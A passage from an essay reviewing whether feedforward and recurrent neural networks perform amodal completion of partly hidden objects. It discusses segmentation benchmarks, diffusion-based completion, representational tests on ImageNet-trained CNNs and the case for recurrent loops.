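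Pooling, which shrinks the image between layers, greatly reduces the number of layers needed. After the image is halved in width and height, one step in the smaller image corresponds to two pixels in the original. With two convolutional layers before each halving, seven convolutional layers and three halvings give a receptive field 52 pixels wide, and an eighth layer extends it to 68. But each position then covers a block of eight by eight pixels, which is too coarse for drawing an outline. Engineers often use a U-Net, a CNN that shrinks the image and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from early layers straight to late ones. These shortcuts only run forwards, so the network is still feedforward.

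Fixed filters can bridge short gaps by themselves. In *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images*, Coutinho, Merhab and colleagues (2026) put four of them in front of LeNet-5, a small, early CNN, and called the result BorderNet. Each filter is seven pixels square and contains a horizontal, vertical or diagonal bar three pixels wide. When a filter lies over a three-pixel gap in a line, it still covers two pixels of the line on each side, so it responds as if the line continued. The researchers trained LeNet-5 and BorderNet on complete images of digits and clothes and tested them on images with black stripes or grids on top.

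BorderNet raised accuracy on the standard set of handwritten digits from 78.8% to 83.9% when the images had stripes three pixels wide and three pixels apart, and from 67.4% to 76.4% when they had a grid of two-pixel lines four pixels apart. The gains are less consistent than the paper's conclusion suggests. BorderNet was ahead in 45 of the 72 comparisons listed, and with stripes six pixels wide and four apart, its accuracy on the same digits was lower, at 31.3% against 35.4%. The results are also doubtful evidence of amodal completion, because BorderNet classifies the digit and never outputs the hidden part. The stripes are as black as the background, so the images look more like digits with pieces deleted than digits behind something.

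### Networks trained to output the hidden part

Amodal segmentation is a more direct test. The network receives a picture and, in most of the work described here, a mask of the visible part of one object. It has to output a mask of the whole object, including the part behind the occluder. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct masks divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 to 100%.

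A network can get an IoU of 50% without completing anything, if half the object is hidden and the network returns only the visible half. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Amodal Ground Truth and Completion in the Wild*, therefore also calculated IoU for the hidden region alone, where returning the visible half scores zero. They compared several networks, all trained on COCOA, a set of about 5,000 photographs for which people drew the full outlines of objects by hand.

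They also tested these networks on their own dataset, MP3D-Amodal, which they made from 3D scans of building interiors. To get the correct mask of a chair partly hidden behind a bed, they projected the scanned chair alone onto the photograph. MP3D-Amodal therefore tests whether a network's completion is correct, whereas COCOA tests whether it agrees with what people imagine, which is arguably the better standard for a theory of perception.

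| Network | Whole object, COCOA | Hidden part, COCOA | Hidden part, MP3D-Amodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier two-stage networks, without the occluder's mask | 69.9% | about 0 | about 0 |
| One-stage convolutional network | 88.0% | 63.8% | 28.0% |
| OccAmodal, which predicts the occluder first | 89.4% | 66.2% | 27.5% |
| SDAmodal, which uses features from an image generator | 90.7% | 71.6% | 38.5% |

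The networks in the first row take a mask of the occluder as input. Without it, they don't extend the visible part at all, yet they still score almost 70% on the whole object. The one-stage network receives no such mask. It combines a U-Net with another CNN that processes the photograph, and it has neither loops nor attention, so it counts as a classic CNN here. Its predictions overlap with the human outlines by 63.8% in the hidden region. It must therefore extract enough information in a single pass about which object is in front to determine where to extend the visible part. Adding one more shortcut connection to its U-Net raised the overlap to 66.4%.

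This is the clearest evidence here that classic CNNs can complete partly hidden objects, but I have two reservations. First, the network is given the visible mask, which marks the object's pixels even when the occluder has cut it into separate pieces, so much of the grouping is already done. Second, the overlap falls to 28.0% on the indoor scenes, which differ in style and in the kinds of object they contain. Part of that drop may come from the change of standard, but if the network had learned general rules of completion, its overlap should have fallen less.

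Of the two newer networks, SDAmodal gained much more from extra training data. When Zhan and colleagues added 1,100 indoor images from other buildings to the training set, OccAmodal's score on the hidden parts of the indoor objects rose from 27.5% to 29.6%, while SDAmodal's rose from 38.5% to 53.7%. SDAmodal takes its features from Stable Diffusion, a large image generator whose weights stay fixed, and turns them into a mask in a single pass. Much of its advantage seems to come from what the generator had learned from a vast number of pictures. But Stable Diffusion also contains attention, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the architecture.

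### Ambiguous shapes

Suppose a bar disappears behind a box, and in the training images such bars turn out to be 40 pixels long half the time and 60 pixels long the other half. A network trained to give the length with squared error as the loss has an average loss of

½ (40 − y)² + ½ (60 − y)²

for an answer y. This is 200 at either true length and only 100 at y = 50. As with the two screens, training pushes the network towards an answer that is never right. With absolute instead of squared error, the best answer is the median, and here every value from 40 to 60 is equally good.

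In a picture, the same averaging produces blur. Each pixel in the uncertain 20-pixel stretch gets the average of "bar" and "no bar", which is grey. A mask hides this problem because the program rounds each pixel up or down, but the rounding can remove part of the object. If a cat's hidden tail is equally likely to point left, right or up, each possible tail pixel has a probability of about one third, so the program rounds them all down and the mask leaves out the tail.

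The choice of loss causes this, so adding loops while keeping the same loss would not fix it. A feedforward network can avoid the average by giving a probability for each whole shape, or by taking a random number as an extra input that selects one of the possibilities. According to the survey *Image Amodal Completion* (2022), most systems that predict hidden shapes assumed a single right answer, while those that also predict hidden colours and textures typically used generative models that allow many.

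### Image generators

In *pix2gestalt*, Ozguroglu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted Stable Diffusion to draw the whole of a partly hidden object. To make training pairs showing the same object covered and uncovered, they took photographs in which an object was closer to the camera than its neighbours, and so probably whole, and pasted another object over it. This gave 837,000 pairs.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means its network learns to predict the random noise added to a picture so that the noise can be subtracted. To produce a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, running the same network at every step. In *pix2gestalt*, the network also receives the photograph and the visible mask at each step.

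Each prediction minimises squared error, so it is still an average, but over a narrower range of possibilities as the noise decreases. In the example of the bar, suppose the network receives the true length plus noise, and the noisy value is 53. If the noise has a standard deviation of 30, the two lengths are almost equally likely, and the best estimate is 50.3. With a standard deviation of 5, a length of 60 is eleven times as likely as 40, and the estimate is 58.3. With a standard deviation of 2, the estimate is 60.0, which is one of the real lengths. With different starting noise, about half of all runs would end at the other length.

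On photographs from COCOA, *pix2gestalt* scored an IoU of 82.87% for the whole object, against a baseline of 67.21% for a system that outlines only the visible parts. The best of three attempts reached 87.10%, but picking the best one requires knowing the correct outline. PCNet, an earlier convolutional network trained on human-drawn masks from the same dataset, scored 82.53%, so *pix2gestalt* led by only 0.34 percentage points on outlines. However, *pix2gestalt* had never trained on that dataset, and it also worked on paintings and visual illusions. A separate program correctly named 43.4% of partly covered objects after *pix2gestalt* completed them, compared with 34.0% from the visible part alone.

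When these systems make mistakes, they often draw plausible edges but get something about the world wrong. *pix2gestalt*, for example, completed one car so that it faced the wrong way. *Open-World Amodal Appearance Completion* (2024), which completes objects of many kinds without extra training, reports that its generator may draw a standing dog when the context suggests that the dog is sitting.

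*Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (Yun and Yang, 2026) uses a language model that can process images to estimate how far the whole object extends and to describe its hidden part. Stable Diffusion then fills in the picture. The language model gives three estimates of the extent, and the system starts with the smallest. If the drawn object touches the border of the estimated region, the system tries the next size up. On COCOA images, the IoU for objects more than half hidden was 75.1%, against 64.8% for *pix2gestalt*. For objects less than one fifth hidden, it was 92.4% against 85.9%. Most of the gain came from the size estimate, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in judging where the object ends. The overall IoU was 74.8% without any guidance and 85.6% with one size estimate, and adding the description did not change it.

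Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Driven Amodal Completion*, divide the planning among several language-model agents. Before an image generator draws anything, the agents identify the occluders, check for any that were missed, estimate how far the object continues and list possible versions of the hidden part. Fifty people each judged the results for 30 images. They considered 74.1% of this system's objects complete, compared with 45.7% for *pix2gestalt*. On 300 artificial images with known answers, the difference in IoU was much smaller, with 74.8% for this system and 71.2% for *pix2gestalt*. People probably preferred this system's results partly because they looked plausible, which is easier to achieve than accuracy.

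Fan and colleagues also found that a system can score well on several common measures by leaving the picture unchanged. These measures compare the result with the visible part of the object, because there is no photograph of the hidden part. For one older system, they replaced every failed completion with the unchanged input. Its error on a standard measure of visual difference fell from 0.450 to 0.153, while people judged only 15.7% of its objects complete.

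### Whether a diffusion model is feedforward

A single run of the network inside a diffusion model is feedforward. To produce a picture, though, the system repeats

z_(t−1) = g(z_t, x, t)

where x is the photograph, z_t is the picture with some noise left in it, and t counts down to zero. This has the same form as a recurrent network that receives a still image at every step, with the half-finished picture as its state. The whole system is therefore recurrent, like a CNN that receives its own last output. Copying the network once per step would remove the loop, but that works for any recurrent network with a fixed number of steps.

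Diffusion models differ from most recurrent networks in two ways. Training never runs the loop, because it teaches the network each step separately, using pictures with artificial noise. The state is also lost once the picture is finished, so it can't help the model keep track of a ball that vanished a second ago. Still, the success of *pix2gestalt* can't count as a success for single-pass networks. If anything, it fits Peters and Kriegeskorte's view that making full use of a generative model takes repeated computation.

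Whether completion needs repeated steps is a separate question. *Single Point, Full Mask* (2025) describes a system that grows the mask of the whole object step by step from a single marked point, while SDAmodal produces its masks in one pass. The most direct comparison comes from video, in *OccJEPA* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which starts from a network that had learned to predict the content of blanked-out regions in video clips. For each clip, the method blanks out everything except the visible part of the object, so the network treats the region behind the occluder as unknown and fills in features for it. The method also keeps the features of the actual image, so each hidden spot has one description of the occluder and another of the inferred object.

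OccJEPA makes two passes, the second with a better-chosen crop of the image. On the hidden regions of one set of computer-generated videos, it scored an IoU of 43.7%, while a diffusion model with 25 steps scored 40.0% and took 32 times as long per frame. The diffusion model was better when less than a fifth of the object was hidden. OccJEPA relies on attention and receives 24 frames at once, some of which may show the part that is hidden in others, so we can conclude little from its results about classic CNNs or still images. But the results show that a system can infer a hidden outline at least as well as a diffusion model without dozens of repeated steps.

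## Whether completion arises in networks trained only to name objects

The one-stage network learned from hand-drawn outlines of whole objects, but most CNNs learn only from photographs with labels such as "lion" or "chair". If these CNNs still represented the hidden parts of things, completion would be a by-product of learning to recognise objects, and Peters and Kriegeskorte's doubts about partly covered shapes would be much less convincing.

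### Naming a lion and completing it

*Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours* (Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caged lion. When the lion was behind thin cage bars, VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN, gave "lion" a probability of 0.777, its highest for any category. When four wider black bars were added, the probability fell to 0.002, and "lion" ranked 75th out of 1,000 categories.

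Neither answer shows whether the network completed the lion. It could have named the first picture from the mane and some patches of fur, without representing the parts behind the bars. It could also, in principle, have joined up the pieces in the second picture and still given the wrong label. Accuracy at naming covered objects therefore can't show whether a network completes them. Baker and colleagues point out that people both recognise objects from fragments and complete them, but consider local completion the more basic process.

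Experimenters can test for completion by comparing a network's internal activity across pictures. For each picture, a layer holds a list of numbers, one per unit, and the distance between two lists measures how differently the layer represents the two pictures. One test uses three pictures of a black square and a white disc on a grey background. The first shows a full square, and the second shows a square with a round notch cut out of one corner, both with the disc some way off. In the third, the disc sits exactly in the notch, and people see a full square partly behind a disc. If a network completes the square, its activity for the third picture should be closer to its activity for the full square than for the notched one.

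This comparison uses invented numbers for a layer of three units in two imaginary networks. Both networks respond in the same way to the first two pictures.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full square, disc apart | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Notched square, disc apart | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Disc in the notch, network A | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Disc in the notch, network B | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In network A, the distance from the covered square to the full one is √(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.7, and the distance to the notched one is √(3² + 4² + 1²) ≈ 5.1. A common way to express the difference is

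index = (d_notched − d_full) / (d_notched + d_full)

which gives (5.1 − 1.7) / (5.1 + 1.7) = 0.5. In network B the two distances swap places, so the index is −0.5. Only network A represents the covered square as if it were whole. Comparing the raw pixels would also give a negative index, because the white of the disc is closer to the grey of an empty notch than to the black of a full corner. A positive index therefore requires a network to do more than copy the image.

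### Occluded and notched squares

The pictures come from a visual-search experiment that Ronald Rensink and James Enns published in 1998. People looked for a notched square among full squares and discs. They found it quickly when the notch was open and more slowly when a disc sat in it. A target is hard to find when it resembles the items around it, so the slower search suggests that vision had completed the square before people could use the notch to find it.

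Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, recreated these pictures for VGG-16, a 16-layer relative of VGG-19. It had learned to name objects from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their index, which has the same form as the one above, compares the distance between two displays that differ only in whether one shape covers the other with the distance between two displays that have the same difference in flat features but no occlusion. For people, they calculated distances from search times, treating a slow search as a short distance.

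The index was positive for people but negative in every layer of VGG-16, although it rose towards zero in the later layers. A copy of the network with random weights showed no such rise, so learning to name objects had moved the representation only part of the way towards people's. Another test, which changed which of the two shapes was in front, gave the same result. Jacob and colleagues also list both effects as absent in AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two versions of ResNet, the deeper of which has 152 layers.

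Those designs all date from 2012 to 2015. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 15 networks, most of them newer. Seven are CNNs, including several trained first on very large image collections and then on ImageNet. The other eight use attention or a substitute for it. They measured whether a full square with the disc separate from it was more similar to the covered square than to the notched one.

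Biscione and colleagues report evidence of amodal completion in their main text, but they use only the layer with the largest effect from each network. They acknowledge in an appendix that this choice favours the network, and when they examine all the layers there, they conclude instead that the differences were minimal and inconsistent. In one ResNeXt, a CNN design that followed ResNet, the effect was largest in the early layers and then disappeared. The covered and notched squares were both very similar to the full one, which left little room for a difference. Most of the study's statistical tests were highly significant, but that means little when a program can generate any number of pictures and the measurements hardly vary. The appendix analysis is more reliable, and its results for the newer CNNs are close to those for the old ones.

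The same networks have trouble with solid shape. People easily tell apart two line-drawn boxes that point in different directions, but find it much harder when only the boxes' Y-shaped junctions remain. Jacob and colleagues found no such advantage for boxes in VGG-16, and Biscione and colleagues found that some networks mostly showed the opposite pattern. If Tse is right that people complete solid bodies rather than flat outlines, the two failures may have the same cause.

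### Search tasks

A small difference in distance may not affect what a network does. *Amodal Completion of Occluded Objects in Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, therefore tested a model on four search tasks that are standard in research on human amodal completion. The model uses VGG-16 to process images.

*Finding any Waldo* (2018) describes a search model that uses this network. The same VGG-16 processes both a picture of the target and the picture to search. The model stores the top layer's response to the target and uses it to adjust how the layer below responds to the search picture, so that places with target-like features stand out. The weights VGG-16 learned from naming photographs stay the same for every target. One experiment included 140 target objects from outside ImageNet's categories, so the method doesn't require a network trained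 to name the target.

A model of this type allows researchers to test for completion through its search behaviour. If VGG-16 represents a covered square as a full one, the model should confuse it with the full squares around it and search inefficiently, as people do. If VGG-16 represents only the visible fragment, the notch should help the model find its target even when a disc fills it. Completing shapes would make the model worse at this task, so it could not easily pass the test just by being generally capable.

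The ICLR study found that neither the feedforward model trained on ImageNet nor a version with a recurrent layer and further training completed occluded objects automatically. *Amodal Completion of Occluded Objects in Deep Neural Networks* concludes that closing the gap with human vision requires more sophisticated ways of extracting and integrating the global structure of a scene.

This is the strongest evidence so far against spontaneous completion in VGG-16. It agrees with what Jacob and colleagues found five years earlier, but it draws on several tasks and on the model's behavior rather than on distances alone. The failure of the recurrent version is more surprising, since recurrence is the most obvious thing to add to a feedforward network. However, that version added only a single recurrent layer to a network design from 2014. Its failure shows that recurrence doesn't produce completion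 by itself, but leaves open what a network with recurrence throughout might learn.

People complete the square automatically, even though doing so slows them down. The networks that drew hidden outlines in photographs were trained to draw them, so their success does not contradict this failure.

### Rounded corners and regular shapes

CNNs do a little better when tested on how a shape continues. In *What do we see behind an occluder?*, Cherian and Arun (2024) start from the observation that people expect a spiky object to stay spiky where it is covered. They made pairs of shapes with the same outline up to the occluder and swapped the hidden parts, so that one version of each shape continued in keeping with its visible part and the other did not.

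In the preprint of *What do we see behind an occluder?*, people searched for an odd one out among partly covered shapes and among consistent or inconsistent completions of those shapes. Their search times for the covered shapes were closer to those for the consistent completions than to those for the inconsistent ones. This held both for shapes with curved or straight corners and for shapes with irregular or symmetric features. Networks trained to categorise objects showed the human pattern only for the shapes with curved or straight corners.

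*Amodal statistical completion of occluded objects*, apparently an earlier account of the same work, reports that for shapes that differed in curvature, the networks' representation of the covered shapes correlated at 0.92 with that of the likely completions and at 0.81 with that of the unlikely ones. For shapes that differed in the number of their features, both correlations were 0.77, so the representation of the covered shapes was no closer to one completion than to the other.

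Cherian and Arun conclude that deep networks seem to extend simple contours but not more complex ones. However, the networks may succeed with corners without extending any contours. If a network only registers which kinds of corner a picture contains, a partly covered shape whose visible corners are rounded will resemble a shape with only rounded corners more than one that also has a few sharp corners, even if the network represents nothing behind the occluder. That would fit Peters and Kriegeskorte's view that CNNs represent things as stuff.

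### Triangles with gaps

People also complete shapes when there is no visible occluder. Three separate corners that point the right way look like a triangle with gaps in its sides. Psychologists call this effect closure, and the most favourable result for CNNs comes from tests of it.

Experimenters compared the activity of Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet, when it was shown complete triangles, three aligned corners, and three corners that each pointed the wrong way. The aligned corners produced activity closer to that for the complete triangle, and this advantage grew as the arms of the corners lengthened from 3 to 29 pixels, reducing the missing portion of each side from 95% to 50%. The fragments always had a different rotation and position from the complete triangle, so overlapping pixels can't explain the effect. The effect disappeared when the same network was trained on random noise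 instead of photographs. In a smaller test, a CNN and an MLP were trained on three categories to similar accuracy, and only the CNN showed closure.

This shows that the activity of a CNN trained to name objects can depend on how separate fragments line up. It is weaker evidence that the network represents the missing sides, because three corners in the right arrangement resemble a triangle even if the network doesn't fill in the gaps. The figures also had no occluder, so the network didn't have to separate the edges of a shape from those of an object in front of it.

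Other tests of closure have given conflicting results. *Finding Closure* (2024) cites one in which CNNs coped with up to about 30% occlusion, and another in which CNNs trained on complete polygons showed no closure with incomplete ones. Both tests relied on accuracy, so the networks may have recognised fragments.

### Illusory contours and overall shape

The remaining evidence concerns the illusory edges of modal completion. Baker and colleagues used a version of Kanizsa's figure in which four discs with wedges cut out suggest a square. Rotating the discs slightly makes the square's sides appear to bulge outwards ("fat") or curve inwards ("thin"). The researchers replaced the last layer of AlexNet with a single output unit and trained that unit's connections on 22,000 figures in which real curves joined the discs. The network misclassified 2.7% of new figures of this kind.

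To find out which parts of the picture the network relied on, the researchers added random noise and lowered the contrast until the network was right about 75% of the time. They then ran 100,000 trials and correlated the brightness of the noise at each pixel with the output, since chance variations in a pixel's brightness will push the answer one way or the other if that pixel matters to the decision. The pixels along the curves mattered when the figure contained real curves, but only those in the discs mattered when the curves were removed. An earlier experiment had found that people's answers were also influenced by the empty region between the discs, as if there were an edge there.

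AlexNet therefore classified the figures correctly without any sign of an illusory contour, even though the training had favoured it by including a real edge in the critical place in every figure. Accuracy is thus a poor guide to whether a network completes contours. The result is limited evidence about amodal completion, because a network might manage one kind of completion without the other, even if people use one process for both, as Baker and colleagues believe. The analysis also treats the network's decision as roughly linear in the pixels, which is not true of a deep network.

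Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found a related weakness in AlexNet and VGG-19. When they disrupted the overall shape of objects but preserved local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. Small changes along the outline ruined the networks' accuracy but caused people no difficulty.

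This seems to conflict with the result for triangles, where the arrangement of the corners clearly mattered. The two results are compatible if a network's activity contains some information about overall shape that hardly affects its choice of label. Baker and colleagues allow for this possibility, which they call the latency problem. A network may be able to capture shape even though it classifies ordinary photographs by other cues, such as texture.

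### Wiring, task or training images

The three main possible explanations for why these networks fail to complete what people complete are that their feedforward wiring is unsuitable, that naming is the wrong task to learn from, and that the training photographs contain too few covered objects. Baker and colleagues suggested the last of these in 2018, along with the lack of recurrence.

Doshi (2025) offers evidence against wiring as the main cause. The study tested contour integration, the ability to pick out a path of separate line segments in a cluttered field. Feedforward CNNs trained on object recognition did not do this in a human-like way, but they did after further training on the task itself, with no recurrent connections added. This training also produced "uncrowding", in which a shape that is hard to identify among its neighbours becomes easier to identify when more neighbours are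 added and group together.

The networks that succeeded had receptive fields that grew gradually from layer to layer. Networks whose receptive fields stayed small until a few final layers covered the whole image did much worse, according to the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*. So differences among feedforward designs may matter as much as the difference between feedforward and recurrent networks. But joining line segments is only one step in completing an object, and these results don't show that a CNN could learn the other steps as readily.

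Several findings suggest that the task a network is trained on affects whether it completes objects. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, VGG-16 with random weights was more sensitive to the overall shape of a figure than to the small shapes that made it up, as people are. After training on ImageNet, it was more sensitive to the small shapes. Jacob and colleagues speculate that this happens because the network has to separate very similar categories, since about 90 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dogs. Fur and ears are probably more useful than an outline for telling terriers apart.

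*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) describes a more direct comparison. It includes ConvNeXt, a recent CNN design, trained by masked autoencoding, in which a network learns to reconstruct blanked-out parts of photographs. These ConvNeXt networks developed representations compatible with human grouping rules. When models trained without labels then received standard classification training, their scores on a test of sensitivity to global structure dropped substantially. The wiring stayed the same, so it can't account for the drop. Simply keeping only the most active units switched on restored much of the lost sensitivity.

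Masked autoencoding itself trains networks to fill gaps, though, which weakens the comparison as a test of spontaneous completion. Learning real categories seems to strengthen some kinds of grouping, even as it weakens the influence of overall shape. Inception showed a smaller closure effect with triangles when it was trained on ImageNet with randomly shuffled labels than with the correct ones.

Coggan and Tong (2024), in *Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like recognition*, report that adding occluders to the training pictures made CNNs recognise covered objects in a more human-like way, as did learning without labels. This doesn't establish completion, because a network trained on many pictures of partly covered lions could become better at naming lions from their manes without needing to represent the hidden part.

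To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to vary the wiring, the training task and the training images independently. They could take one CNN design, with and without loops, and train each version either to name objects or to predict their hidden parts, on photographs with or without added occluders. They would then test all eight networks on the covered and notched squares, at a layer chosen in advance and with shapes absent from training. If the networks trained to name objects passed only when their training photographs contained occluders, the images would explain the earlier failures. If only the networks trained to predict hidden parts passed, the explanation would be the task, and if only the networks with loops passed, it would be the wiring.

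No study described here does all of this, and the existing ones use different tests, so any ranking of the causes is provisional. The evidence suggests that training matters more than architecture, at least for simple contours, because CNNs without recurrent connections learned contour integration when trained for it, while adding a recurrent layer to VGG-16 did not produce automatic completion. There is also reason to expect little completion from training only to name objects, because the loss depends only on the label. If the mane is enough to identify a lion, representing the rest of the animal does not reduce the loss.

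## Recurrence: what loops add for partly hidden objects, and what extra layers add instead

Adding a recurrent layer to VGG-16 did not make it complete covered squares. Many researchers still expect loops to help with partly hidden objects, in part because the brain has so many loops. In the visual areas that identify objects, sideways or backward connections are about as dense as forward ones. With a still picture, a loop can help only by making better use of the same evidence, which extra feedforward layers might do just as well.

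### Lateral and feedback connections

A recurrent CNN can have two kinds of loop. Lateral connections run between units in the same layer, and feedback connections run from a higher layer to a lower one. Ernst, Triesch and Burwick (2019), in *Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders*, built networks with both. The input to layer l at step t is

z_l(t) = B_l · h_(l−1)(t) + L_l · h_l(t−1) + T_l · h_(l+1)(t−1)

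Here h is a layer's activity, and B, L and T are the weights of the forward, lateral and feedback connections. The forward term uses the current activity of the layer below, while the other two use activity from the previous step.

Lateral connections are well suited to continuing an edge behind a box. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, point out that there may be too many possible contours for a network to hold a template of each, but all follow the same local rules about which neighbouring pieces go together. The outline of 20 segments had about 3.5 billion versions, but a rule for a single joint has only three cases (left, right or straight). A layer with lateral connections can apply the rule at every joint at once and then repeat it, so the clear stretches settle early and provide context for the unclear ones.

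Repeating a layer can also carry information across a gap. Bridging 50 pixels took 25 layers of three-by-three filters. A single layer with three-by-three lateral filters can do it in about 25 steps, because information spreads one pixel further at each step. With 64 filters per layer, the lateral connections have 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights, whereas 25 separate layers would have 921,600. Both approaches need about the same amount of arithmetic.

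Feedback connections can bring knowledge of whole objects to lower layers. Once a high layer has tentatively identified a ball partly hidden by a box, its feedback can increase the activity of lower-layer units that represent the ball's round outline, including the hidden part.

### Restoring a stored pattern

The simplest model of how loops fill in missing parts is a network that John Hopfield described in 1982. Every unit connects to every other unit and holds either 1 or −1. To store a pattern p, set the weight between units i and j to

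w_ij = p_i · p_j, with w_ii = 0

For the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), this gives a weight of 1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, which agree, and a weight of −1 between all other pairs. The network then updates one unit at a time, giving it the sign of its weighted input:

s_i ← sign(Σ_j w_ij · s_j)

Suppose the last unit is blank, so the state is (1, 1, −1, 0). That unit's input is (−1)(1) + (−1)(1) + (1)(−1) = −3, so it becomes −1, and one update restores the pattern. This is associative completion, in which the network uses the parts of a pattern that are present to fill in the missing part.

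A quantity called energy measures how well a state fits the weights:

E = −Σ w_ij · s_i · s_j, counting each pair once

With the last unit blank, the three pairs among the other units all fit, and the energy E is −3. After the update, all six pairs fit, and E is −6. Updating one unit at a time never raises the energy, so the network settles into a low point, called an attractor, where further updates change nothing.

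Amodal completion requires more than associative completion. Suppose the last unit holds 1 because a box covers that spot. Its input is still −3, so it switches to −1, and the energy falls from 0 to −6. The network has restored the ball, but it no longer represents the box. It would also fill in a real notch in the ball at that spot, whereas people see the notch.

Giving inferred features their own units solves the first problem. One set of units keeps the observed values (1, 1, −1, 1), and another set settles on (1, 1, −1, −1), so the network represents both the box and the surface behind it. The network also needs a signal that something covers the fourth position, to avoid filling in real notches.

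### Unrolling a loop into layers

The main reply to the case for recurrence is that any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps has a feedforward equivalent. Three steps of h_t = F(h_(t−1), x) amount to

h₃ = F(F(F(h₀, x), x), x)

Three layers with identical weights, each also receiving the picture x directly, compute exactly the same thing as one layer looped three times. Engineers call this replacement of a loop with layers unrolling. A feedforward network's layers don't have to share weights, so the unrolled network is only one of many networks that training could produce. On this view, researchers who add loops restrict themselves to a special case.

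Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte reply that feedforward networks are a special case of recurrent ones, since any feedforward network is a recurrent network whose loops have zero weight. They also object that an unrolled network may not be realistic, by which they mean able to fit into the animal's brain or run on the available hardware. A recurrent network reuses the same connections at each step, while the unrolled version needs a separate physical copy of them for every step and may become too large. Reuse saves space only when repeating one operation is useful, as with the rule for joining edges, so not every deep network can be reduced to a small recurrent one.

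They also point out that a recurrent network can adjust its depth to the picture. They describe a network by Spoerer and colleagues that stops once its confidence reaches a set threshold, which happens quickly for many images and takes longer for hard ones. Raising the threshold made the network slower and more accurate. At each setting, it was about as accurate as a feedforward network that used the same amount of arithmetic, so one recurrent network could stand in for several feedforward ones.

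Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte also report that Liao and Poggio made the layers of ResNets share weights, as in an unrolled loop, and that these networks performed about as well as ordinary ResNets. This supports the claim that a network can reuse weights, and so need fewer of them, with little loss in performance, but it gives no reason to expect a loop to outperform separate layers.

### Delayed responses and masks

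People need extra time to recognise partly covered objects. According to Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, brain responses that distinguish between objects emerge about 50 to 100 milliseconds later when an object is partly covered.

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, tried to interrupt this extra processing. Observers saw a picture for 25 to 150 milliseconds and sorted it into one of five categories. Many pictures showed only fragments of an object, visible through small windows at random positions. Observers were right 80% of the time with 35% of the object visible and 59% of the time with 10% visible, compared with 20% for guessing. A mask, which is a noise pattern shown straight after the picture, greatly reduced accuracy on fragments but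 affected whole objects only at the shortest exposures.

The usual interpretation is that the first forward wave of signals has already passed when the mask arrives, so the mask mainly disrupts signals travelling around loops. Consistent with this, the pictures whose recognition was most impaired by masking also tended to evoke later responses, recorded by electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients. The correlation was a modest 0.37 and came from two electrodes.

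Neither delays nor masking can show that loops are responsible. A longer feedforward route or a weak signal that builds up slowly would also take more time, and a mask could interrupt either. Kang and colleagues conclude only that the processing is extended in time. Thielen and colleagues found such varied timings for amodal completion that they suspect a mixture of forward, lateral and feedback processing.

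### Networks with and without loops

Tang and colleagues gave the same fragments to AlexNet and several other feedforward CNNs. They trained a simple classifier to recognize the five categories from the networks' responses to whole objects, then tested it on the fragments. It did much better than chance, but worse than people when less than 40% of the object was visible. Training AlexNet further on the 325 whole objects did not help at low visibility.

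They then connected the 4,096 units of AlexNet's top feature layer to one another as in a Hopfield network, with each whole object as an attractor. Accuracy on the fragments rose to 57%, a significant improvement over the same layer without loops. As the network ran, its activity for a fragment of a chair moved towards its activity for whole chairs. Feeding in a mask after two steps reduced accuracy to 37%, compared with 58% when the mask came after 256 steps. Masking has a similar effect on people.

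This shows that associative completion can help a CNN recognise fragments. The experiment is a poor test of what feedforward networks can learn, though, because none of those tested had trained on incomplete objects. Tang and colleagues deliberately left out such training because people can categorise fragments of unfamiliar shapes without practice. But when Kang and colleagues tested networks trained only on uncovered objects, accuracy was about 20% lower on covered ones, so the lack of training is a serious handicap for a network. The loop also gave AlexNet many extra processing steps, and Tang and colleagues note that a feedforward network with an extra layer for each step could do the same.

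Ernst and colleagues trained all their networks on covered objects. In each picture, the target was a digit standing behind two, three or four others. The recurrent networks made fewer errors than feedforward networks with a similar number of weights. Over four steps, the activity in their last hidden layer moved closer to the activity for the uncovered target, relative to that for the digits in front. A follow-up, *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects* (Ernst, Triesch and Burwick, 2019), used handwritten digits and computer-generated pictures of 79 household objects. It gives these error rates:

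| Network | Digits, one view | Household objects, one view | Household objects, two views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 12.6% | 21.2% | 8.1% |
| Feedforward, twice as many filters | 11.9% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| With lateral connections | 8.7% | 18.9% | 6.4% |
| With lateral and feedback connections | 8.7% | 18.2% | 6.2% |

The network with both kinds of loop has slightly fewer weights than the feedforward network with extra filters, so the number of weights doesn't explain its advantage. The advantage is clear for digits but small for household objects, where the error rates with 80% of the object covered were 50.2% with loops and 51.7% without. Adding the view from a second eye made far more difference than any loop, because it shows parts of the object that are hidden from the first.

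All these networks have only two hidden layers, and the recurrent ones run for four steps. Ernst and colleagues matched the networks on number of weights but not on number of successive operations, so the recurrent networks' advantage could come from longer processing rather than from the loops themselves.

### Computational depth in 23 networks

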